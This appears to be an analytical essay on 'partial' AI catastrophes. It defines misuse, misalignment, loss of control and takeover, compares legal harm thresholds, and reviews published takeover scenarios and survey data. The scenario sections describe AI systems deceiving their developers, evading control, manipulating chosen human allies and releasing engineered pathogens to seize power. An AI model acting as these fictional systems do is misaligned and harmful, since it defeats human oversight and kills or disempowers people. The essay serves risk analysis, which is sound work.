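# Uneven AI catastrophes: when advanced systems harm some people and leave others alone

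## What counts as a partial AI catastrophe

A partial AI catastrophe is a disaster in which advanced AI systems, or people using them, kill or ruin a large number of people while a substantial part of humanity escapes that harm. It is less well known than the other catastrophe people fear from AI, human extinction. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter asking the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes loss of control over a superhuman AI as the AI scenario with the most direct link to that outcome. Partial catastrophes fall between ordinary accidents and extinction. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of the world's population, a machine takeover could destroy some countries and leave others more or less alone, or a government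 could turn AI-run weapons on only one ethnic group.

### The basic terms

Misuse means that people use a working AI system to do harm, and the system does what they want. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. By this definition, a system can be perfectly aligned to a murderer, so fixing misalignment would not by itself reduce misuse.

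Some known examples of misalignment are mundane. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on advisers from over 30 countries, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent's goal had matched the intended one only because of how the training levels were laid out.

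If people cannot correct a system like that, they have lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues use a broader definition, which applies once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They also summarise a scheme by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that grades such events by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). "Deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but not persistent, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Many partial catastrophes would be bounded, with many people dying but the survivors managing to switch the system off.

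An AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, is at the far end of the scale. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt excludes AIs that some human group controls, so a coup by people using obedient AI is misuse, not takeover. He also excludes AIs that acquired their power by paying or trading with humans and largely kept to the deal. A takeover in this sense need not kill anybody, but it does disempower people, meaning that they lose the ability to influence their own future. People can also be disempowered without a takeover, if institutions gradually hand decisions to machines until nobody can take them back.

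Extinction is the death of every human. Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it, so a disaster with a few thousand survivors is omnicide but not extinction.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures together, outside the laboratory, and somebody would have to deploy it where it could do damage. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Both assessments are decent evidence about the systems they covered but weak evidence about later ones. The studies Uuk and colleagues reviewed cover systems available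 up to mid-2025, and the self-replication tests that Bengio and colleagues chart used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the models on sale at the end of 2026.

### How large is a catastrophe?

People who argue about AI catastrophe can mean outcomes that differ by billions of deaths without noticing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer, points out that some experts use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. So when one person puts the chance of doom at 20% and another at 10%, they may be forecasting different events rather than disagreeing about the same one.

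The 2013 version of philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person through a locality and the whole globe to all future generations, and severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. An existential risk is at the extreme of both scales, crushing for everyone and for all generations to come. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Bostrom defines such a risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of a desirable future.

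On a grid of scope and severity, partial AI catastrophes belong in the crushing column, but outside the corner for existential catastrophes. The grid goes from local to global in a single step, so a disaster that kills two billion people across five continents and spares the other six billion is hard to place in either row.

Other people draw their lines by counting.

| Who draws the line | Name of the event | Where the line lies |
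|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Bostrom and Milan Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage |
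| Global Challenges Foundation | Global catastrophe | 10% of the world's population |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophe | 10% of humanity killed within five years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive |

The tournament in the last two rows was a 2022 forecasting exercise in which subject experts and practised forecasters debated the odds of such events. Its threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, now about 820 million people, which is some 16 million times higher than the threshold in the two state laws. By the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which would fall short of the tournament's threshold. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people on one contested estimate, which would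 far exceed the threshold but still be well short of extinction.

The smallest numbers in the table are the ones with legal force. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with an enormous amount of computing power, will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown above. Only certain conduct by the model counts:

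- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended New York bill, published by the State Senate, uses the same definition. Both states began with a higher threshold. An earlier California draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported a threshold of 100 or more in the original New York bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the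 Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

Legislators regulate partial disasters, while the arguments that made AI risk famous concern total ones. The laws technically cover both, since a disaster that killed everyone would pass their threshold of more than fifty deaths. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. But these remedies depend on a working state government, so they suit disasters that most people survive, or warning signs of worse ones.

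Even among partial disasters, the legal definition leaves out a lot. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over years, one person at a time. Both laws also exempt risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths from a lawful military operation would not count, however many there were. A developer's internal threshold can also differ from the legal one. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' published safety frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

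### Who escapes, and why

Nearly all of these thresholds are based on the number of deaths. Defining a partial catastrophe also requires counting the people who escaped, because having some survivors is not enough. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to weaponise anthrax, wanted to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members. If it had succeeded, the result would still have been omnicide despite the survivors, and it might well have counted as extinction under the tournament's rule.

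The definition is deliberately loose at the lower end. An attack that kills most of an ethnic minority of forty thousand people is far below any global threshold, but it is plainly a catastrophe for some people and not for others. Averages hide such harms. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but you would learn little from a worldwide death rate about what that was like or whom it happened to. Expected fatalities, a common measure in writing on AI takeover, have the same weakness. This is the average share of people killed, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An expected share of 50% could mean an even chance that everyone or no one dies, or a certainty that half of humanity dies.

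It is often better to ask why people survived than how many did. There are at least four possible reasons, and writers on the subject tend not to distinguish them.

Some people may survive because they are out of the way. The standard worry is that AI-run factories, power plants and computing could expand so fast that they make Earth unlivable as a side effect. Suppose the systems behind this expansion are indifferent, giving no weight to whether humans live or die. Unlike hostile systems, they would not hunt anyone. They would kill people by using up their land, water or air, so people whose surroundings they never touched would live.

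The AI system, or whoever runs it, may have a reason to keep other people alive. The reason can be practical. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people may help an AI retain human allies during a transitional period. The reason can also be slight concern, a preference for human survival that is real but very small compared with the AI's other aims. If the system has the resources of a planet or more, even a preference that small could decide whether billions of people live.

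Other people escape harm because nobody chose them as a target, which happens mostly in cases of misuse. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. If a regime set such weapons to kill the members of one group, everyone else would not be attacked, at least as long as the weapons could distinguish them from the group.

Finally, some people are hard to reach. The attacker would kill them too, but they live on a remote island or in a bunker, or there are too many of them in too many places.

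The reason people are spared matters because these protections fail in different ways. Distance from the factories stops helping once the factories spread. Being useful protects people until a machine can do their job. Not being a target protects them only while the attacker's targets stay the same. Being hard to reach depends on the attacker's abilities as well as the victim's location, so this protection should weaken as AI systems become more capable. A fishing village in the South Pacific might be remote, unthreatening and far from any data centre, and its inhabitants would have no way of knowing which of these was keeping them alive.

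### Why mass death is not yet extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument, separate from any argument for mass death. Human populations are spread out geographically, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after modern institutions had gone. An AI-driven process that devastated the world's institutions would therefore remain a partial catastrophe unless some additional mechanism eliminated the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that any extinction scenario, whatever its cause, must kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

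Sienicki and Sienicki lay the path out as a chain. A hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation and recovery fail too. Each link needs its own evidence. For the final step they use a conditional probability, Q, the chance of avoiding the terminal outcome given that the catastrophe happens. Applied to extinction alone, this gives

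P(extinction by way of a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe or Q, the chance that somebody survives one. If, to use made-up numbers, the first is 20% and Q is 0.9, extinction by this path has a probability of 2%, and the other 18% consists of catastrophes that somebody survives. Not all of these are partial catastrophes, because Q includes both a world that has lost a tenth of its people and a world with one surviving village. An argument that establishes only the first number establishes a risk of mass death, but people quite often present such arguments as if they had also settled Q.

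Dispersal is a strong defence against a shock that strikes and passes, such as a war or a crop failure, but a much weaker one against something that keeps looking for survivors or changes the atmosphere for everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki establish where the burden of proof lies, but not whether anyone can meet it.

They also distinguish extinction from two other endpoints. In irreversible civilisational collapse, humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity needed for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it. The death toll alone is not enough to determine which of these has happened.

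### Hard cases

Suppose an AI takeover kills no one, and eight billion people go on living comfortably but have no say in anything. This is not a partial catastrophe by the definition at the start, because everyone loses power. If that loss is bad enough to count as ruin, the catastrophe is total even though no one died. If a few people keep their power, such as the leaders of a company whose AI obeys them, the harm is uneven, and the cause is misuse rather than takeover in Greenblatt's sense.

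Survivors in a shelter are harder to classify. Greenblatt observes that an AI with an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. He would not count this as extinction, because those people are alive, but they have lost their homes, their freedom and the planet. Whether the catastrophe is partial therefore depends on the harm in question. If the harm is death, the catastrophe is partial when the shelter holds half of humanity and omnicide when it holds three thousand people. If the harm is ruin, the catastrophe is not partial in either case, because the people in the shelter suffer it too. Greenblatt allows that living people could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse, but his count of the dead does not include those outcomes.

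If an AI scans a person's brain, runs the scan as software and disposes of the body, Greenblatt counts this as a death only if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. He treats drastic alterations of a person in a similar way, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to make them highly approve of the AI. Their later approval cannot be the test, because the rewired people would report that they were delighted. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define extinction biologically, as there being no living members of *Homo sapiens*. If every human on Earth freely chose to become software, this would count as an extinction under the strict biological definition but would involve no deaths under Greenblatt's. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to revise how bad this is. Greenblatt's rule is more useful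 for partial catastrophes because it separates victims from people who volunteered.

An attack can also do much more harm than intended. A group might design a pathogen to kill one population, only for it to spread to all of them. The definition classifies events by their results, so if almost everyone died, this would be omnicide, even though the attackers intended a partial catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo is the reverse case, since its aim was nearly universal but its attacks were local. One drawback of judging by results is that two groups with the same plan can end up in different categories through luck. Judging by intentions would be worse, because much of what people fear from AI involves no intention to kill anyone. A pathogen that spreads to every population also doesn't necessarily kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that for a disease to cause extinction on its own, it would have to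 reach nearly every human and also be extremely lethal or cause infertility at extremely high rates.

The last difficulty is choosing the period over which to count deaths. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of it. Everyone now alive will be dead by then anyway, so his test depends on whether they have living descendants. If an AI killed a third of humanity in its first decade and slowly caused the rest to die out by year 250, the catastrophe would still look partial in year 50. A short period can miss a slow catastrophe altogether. If a tenth of humanity died at an even pace over thirty years, fewer than 2% would die in any five-year period, and the tournament's definition of a catastrophe would never apply. The two state laws, which cover single incidents, might not apply either. Any claim that a catastrophe is partial therefore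 needs a date, and in a slow disaster the claim stays provisional as long as the cause of the deaths persists.

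## What published scenarios say about who survives

In most detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, some people outlive others by months or years, but nearly everyone is dead by the end. The scenarios differ a good deal on who lives longer and why.

Eight of the best-known published scenarios have a full plot. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five, each with a different answer to who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. The sixth is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a dated, step-by-step scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The last two are the story of an AI named Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a 2025 takeover story by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood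 Research. People use AI to kill in three of the eight stories and have lost control of it in the other five.

### Land, distance and hiding places

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an unintended omnicide, people die mainly because machines take over the land. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, gain legal rights in more and more jurisdictions, and by 2030 join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods, and humans become a minority of consumers and voters. Then, in one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Some regions also fill with pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

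For a while in this story, whether people eat depends on where they live and what they own. Regions that still farm have food. A tiny fraction of people also stay economically relevant because they own robots, in places where the law still lets humans own machines more intelligent than themselves. This is the closest any of the eight stories comes to a catastrophe divided by geography, but the division is temporary. Critch and Tsimerman explain why people can't stop the process in places where robots outnumber human voters. They don't explain why places where humans still own the machines would give up their farms too, even though one might expect people to survive there.

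In the race ending of AI 2027, there is almost no stage at which AI harms some people and leaves others alone. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, votes 6–4 to keep using a model called Agent-4 despite warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In 2029 that successor and its Chinese rival merge their aims in a joint system called Consensus-1, which the public takes for a peace deal. Most diseases then have cures, poverty has ended and the basic income is luxurious. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it expands around people, over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 people are too much of an impediment, so Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers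 and sailors on submarines.

Distance and hiding places therefore protect people only briefly in AI 2027. But Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, calls biological doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it, and asks what happens when both sides have AI superpowers. If he is right, an attack of this kind might well kill many people and leave many others alive, an outcome that none of the eight stories has.

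In two more of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, no group is protected, and anyone who survives does so by luck. In one, countries automate their factories, farms and armies and trade less with each other, so they have less to lose from a war. They leave border defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones with pre-set "red lines". One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another country's line, and leaders who want to back down look weak to their voters. The machines keep fighting even as the people they defend die out, and the global war kills almost all humans. In the other story, small groups who want humanity dead rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds until it works, then carry it out.

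### People an AI or a company has a use for

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and comes to fear that rival AIs will emerge from military laboratories it can't get into. Sable wants to weaken human control without losing the power stations and data centres it runs on. It concludes that a disease that lets it choose whom to save would serve it better than one that kills particular people.

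The disease that follows gives people cancers. A small public version of Sable can work out a cure for each patient with about an hour of computing, so people use every available AI chip to run it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, which meets the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. A disproportionate number of the dead are AI researchers, because many were at a San Francisco conference when the disease began to spread. Robots fill the empty jobs, the cancers return, and a shrinking human population maintains the infrastructure alongside the machines. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to redesign itself, becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs workers. Everyone dies, probably because they are deliberately killed, but otherwise from side effects such as boiling oceans or blocked sunlight.

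Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* gives the favoured people a larger role. Its AI, U3, also fears rivals. It tricks the United States and China into a war and then releases engineered pathogens. Beforehand, it picks out criminal groups and cult leaders who look easy to manipulate, and vaccinates them or sends them protective suits. These people staff its hidden factories under constant surveillance, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning. After a fifth of humanity has died, U3 offers governments vaccines and resistant crops in exchange for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities, so accepting the AI's protection makes Russians a target for other humans.

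By January 2027 in the story, 3% of humanity, or roughly 250 million people, is alive. Many of them have found ways to filter their air but are starving. Clymer has bought a bio shelter for his own family, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the story.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of killing by AI, people choose which side to take. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of humans, but less than half, accept them as the new government. These loyalists include the staff of the company that built the robots. A war follows that kills a large portion of humanity, and the loyalists win with the AIs' help. Their lives afterwards are pleasant, and many of them fall in love with the AI systems assigned to pacify them. Meanwhile, the two AIs in power build a robot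 economy that can run without people. Once it works, they begin harvesting living things, including humans, for materials and fuel.

Being close to the technology protects the robot company's staff for a time, but it gets the researchers in Sable's story killed early. It also protects the staff in Critch and Tsimerman's story of killing by an institution, in which robotics companies have become self-sufficient and are fighting their own governments. One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine, intending the vaccine to protect its employees and serve as a bargaining chip. It releases the weapon, the bargaining fails, and most humans die in the following months.

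Critch and Tsimerman don't say what happens to the vaccinated staff, and they say only that "most" humans die. If "most" means 60%, this scenario is a partial catastrophe, although they list it as an omnicide. They classify it as intentional either way, under a rule that an omnicide counts as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only a subset of people and almost everyone died. They compare this to transferred intent in homicide law, where a murderer is also guilty of murdering any bystanders killed in the attack.

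In the takeover stories, the length of the uneven stage seems to depend on how long the AI can wait before acting. Consensus-1 has no rival and waits until it is sure to win, so it never has to favour one group of people over another. Sable and U3 fear competitors and act while they still need human labour, so they have to keep some people alive. If this pattern is more than a storytelling convention, uneven harm is more likely when several AI systems compete or when one acts before it is ready.

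### People still alive at the end

Only Clymer's story has survivors whom the AI, U3, decides to keep for good. By 2031 robots outnumber human labourers and U3 no longer needs its allies. It could kill everyone, but it has "a grain of morality" left, which is enough because keeping people alive and happy takes few resources. U3 builds glass domes to protect the survivors from the ruined biosphere and the rising heat. Inside, people tend gardens and work alongside charming robots. Some recover and enjoy themselves, while others feel they are living in a zoo.

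The domes are much like the shelter in Ryan Greenblatt's example, and they make the ending just as hard to classify.

Clymer's plot and the story of the two AI rulers are nearly the same until their endings. An AI divides humanity, wins a war with human help, keeps its subjects comfortable and builds a robot economy to replace them. It then houses the survivors in domes in one story and turns them into building material in the other. Only a sentence or so about the AI's motives accounts for the difference, and nothing earlier in either plot would let a reader predict the ending.

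*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI that the physicist Max Tegmark set out in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "zookeeper" aftermath, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "conquerors", the AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In "descendants", AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit, so that people see the machines as worthy children. In several of the other nine, people live in reasonable comfort under or beside AI.

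In Conn's summary of the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0*, only the zookeeper scenario has an AI keeping "some humans". SuperSummary's guide to the book sorts the scenarios into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. A world where some people have died and the rest are kept like zoo animals doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

AI 2027 ends with something that resembles survival. Robots scan the dead victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Under Greenblatt's rule, the scanned people count as dead. By 2035 there are also bioengineered human-like creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves. They satisfy one of Agent-4's leftover drives by sitting in office-like rooms and approving of everything they see on their screens, but their existence does not help anyone who was alive in 2029.

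### Scenarios with no death toll

Two other well-known pieces describe how AI could go badly wrong without giving a death toll. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. In the gentler one, machine learning gets better at meeting goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving what people wanted, such as fewer crimes. Companies, police forces and legislatures drift towards the measurable goals. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Some states may try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. This part ends with people disempowered, and Christiano doesn't mention anyone being killed.

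In the harsher part of Christiano's scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack gives them an opening, and then automated systems fail in a cascade that people can't reverse. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction" but gives no number. He adds that people could lose control without bloodshed. For example, military leaders might issue an order one day and get no response.

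Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, asks what could make the arrival of human-level AI go very badly "for the U.S. or humanity at large". Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, concentrates on the United States partly because he lives there. He sorts the possibilities into five overlapping families:

- catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, on a global or national scale;
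- catastrophic misalignment, in which AI disempowers people or causes them mass harm;
- concentration of power, either in a wealthy "overclass" or in a government that uses AI to end democracy;
- a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democracies;
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to a disaster with no single cause.

Several of these scenarios are uneven by definition. If authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones, the harm falls on the losing countries. If a permanent underclass forms, the overclass benefits greatly. Barak also worries about governments using AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to target political opponents. None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, and most of it could ruin one country while leaving its neighbours unharmed.

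Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be through the "hot mess" scenario. He sketches one version, in which job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for the most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and restricts new models, so the best AI goes only to the laboratories and the security services. China starts its own secret programme. The sketch ends with one side believing it has a brief advantage and being tempted to strike first. A war that starts this way could kill thousands of people or billions. Barak compares it to the First World War, a very uneven catastrophe that no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

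| Story | Cause | Victims | Survivors, for a time or for good | Reason for survival | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland (Critch and Tsimerman) | Machine economy takes the land | The hungry, region by region | Regions that still farm; robot owners | Machines have not yet taken their food supply | Most remaining people starve |
| Drone war (Critch and Tsimerman) | Automated defences escalate | Almost everyone | A few at most | Luck | Almost all dead |
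| Company vaccine (Critch and Tsimerman) | Firm at war releases a disease | Most humans | The firm's staff | Private vaccine | Most dead; fate of staff untold |
| Rehearsed attack (Critch and Tsimerman) | Groups who want humanity dead | Most or all humans | A few at most | Luck | Most or all dead |
| AI rulers (Critch and Tsimerman) | AI takeover and war | Opponents, then everyone | Loyalists | Took the AIs' side; still useful | Rulers harvest the remaining humans |
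| Race ending (AI 2027) | AI clears people out of its way | Nearly everyone within hours | People in bunkers and submarines, briefly | Hard to reach | Extinction; scans and bred creatures remain |
| Sable (SuperSummary) | Disease, then planetary engineering | A tenth in six months, then everyone | Patients with cures; workers | AI needs its infrastructure | Extinction |
| U3 (Clymer) | War, then disease | 97% of humanity | Allies; people with clean air | Usefulness, later slight concern | Survivors in domes |
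| Whimper (Christiano) | AI pursues measurable goals | No deaths described | Presumably nearly everyone | No one is trying to kill them | Disempowerment |
| Bang (Christiano) | Cascade of automation failures | Number not given | Number not given | Not given | Permanent loss of control |
| Hot mess (Barak) | Many crises, then a first strike | Number not given | Number not given | Not given | Open |
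| Zookeeper (Conn) | Omnipotent AI | Not given | Some humans | AI keeps them | Captivity |

### Which stories researchers found likely

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among five causes and "other". Three of the causes were takeover scenarios, one involving a single superintelligence and the others taken from the two parts of Christiano's piece. The remaining two were deliberate misuse and a war that AI made worse.

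On average, respondents put about half the probability on the three takeover scenarios, 26% on war and misuse together, and 25% on "other". But respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, notes that the respondents were people who work on AI safety and governance, not AI experts in general. The choice of sample can greatly affect the estimates. In an earlier survey that the post describes, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. The 2020 figures are also old, and there is little newer data. *Why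 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

Nobody asked the 75 researchers who would survive. An existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive, and of the five scenario descriptions, only the one for Christiano's harsher part mentioned extinction, as an alternative to humans permanently losing all influence. The researchers put half the probability on takeover, but that could include outcomes in which people survive. They put 25% on "other" scenarios, and most of the ones they described had no public write-up, so the published scenarios leave out a good part of what worried them.

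### Why the stories end as they do

Critch and Tsimerman's five stories have so few survivors because they were written to explain how humanity could go extinct. Scientists had warned of extinction, and people kept asking "But how?" A disaster that half of humanity survived would have been outside the stories' scope. Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories exhaustive, which is true for omnicides, but we can't infer from this how likely an omnicide is compared with a smaller disaster.

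Clymer also chose a bad case on purpose. He told the podcast that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and that the story is roughly how he imagines one if progress is very fast. The story's pandemic starts in June 2026, a date that has passed without one. Christiano opened a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, by warning that its outcome was worse than he expected. People who write to explain a danger reasonably pick vivid versions of it, so a count of how their stories end is not a forecast.

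Selection doesn't explain everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, because it seemed most plausible to them after they had explored many other branches, though they say they aren't particularly attached to it. Barak finds their scenario much more realistic than the Sable scenario because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability. He still thinks it less likely than he once might have, since today's models mostly fail in ways related to their assigned task and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He admits he hasn't defined this pattern precisely or shown that it will last.

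Unlike most storytellers, Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their Sable story as a prediction and treat the plot as illustration. They compare this to playing Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any human that you can predict you will lose even though you can't predict its moves. The comparison is a good argument for expecting defeat but a poor one for expecting death, because losing at chess doesn't determine what the winner does with you afterwards. To predict death, they also need a claim about what a superintelligence would do with the Earth, and they assume that claim in the story without testing it.

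In five of the eight plotted stories, some group has food, medicine or protection for a time while others die. In three of those five, most or all of that group dies later. Christiano remarks that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and this applies to the partial harm in the middle of a story as much as to its end. The killing continues for different reasons in different stories. The farms disappear because nothing stops the machine economy from spreading, and Sable's workers die because robots can replace them. For a catastrophe to stay partial, something has to interrupt the killing. The attack might fail, the survivors might win, or the AI might have some reason to leave people alone. Clymer gives such a reason in one sentence.

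## Whether an indifferent AI would leave anyone alone

An AI that gave no weight to human life would have no motive to hunt people down, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would kill everyone anyway. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The post is only about what follows if an AI is totally indifferent. Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly, but he doesn't defend that view there.

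### Why indifference might kill everyone

Soares's argument makes four claims:

- The AI has aims that it can serve better with more resources.
- The matter and energy on Earth, and the sunlight that reaches it, are resources.
- The AI can take these as well as everything in space, so it never has to choose between them.
- Having built one superintelligence, humans could build another, which might compete with it.

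The possibility of a rival would give the AI a reason to kill people even if it had no use for the planet. But an AI that kills people because they might threaten it isn't indifferent to them, so whether indifference alone would kill people depends on how many resources the AI wants.

Living things have some value as fuel, though not much. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that an average square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in its plants and animals. Burning every living thing on a plot would therefore provide a one-time gain equal to about ten days of its sunlight. Soares thinks even this would be worth taking for an AI, because a faster start would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Paul Christiano,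 in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, calls the gain a rounding error. He worries more that very fast industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate as a by-product. If he is right, people would die from losing their habitat, possibly without the AI ever attacking them directly.

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the abundance of energy in space wouldn't by itself lead an AI to leave Earth alone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. This seems right to me as a reply to the argument that we're safe because space is big, which is all Yudkowsky intends it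 to refute.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the same reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of what it gets from the state of each one:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

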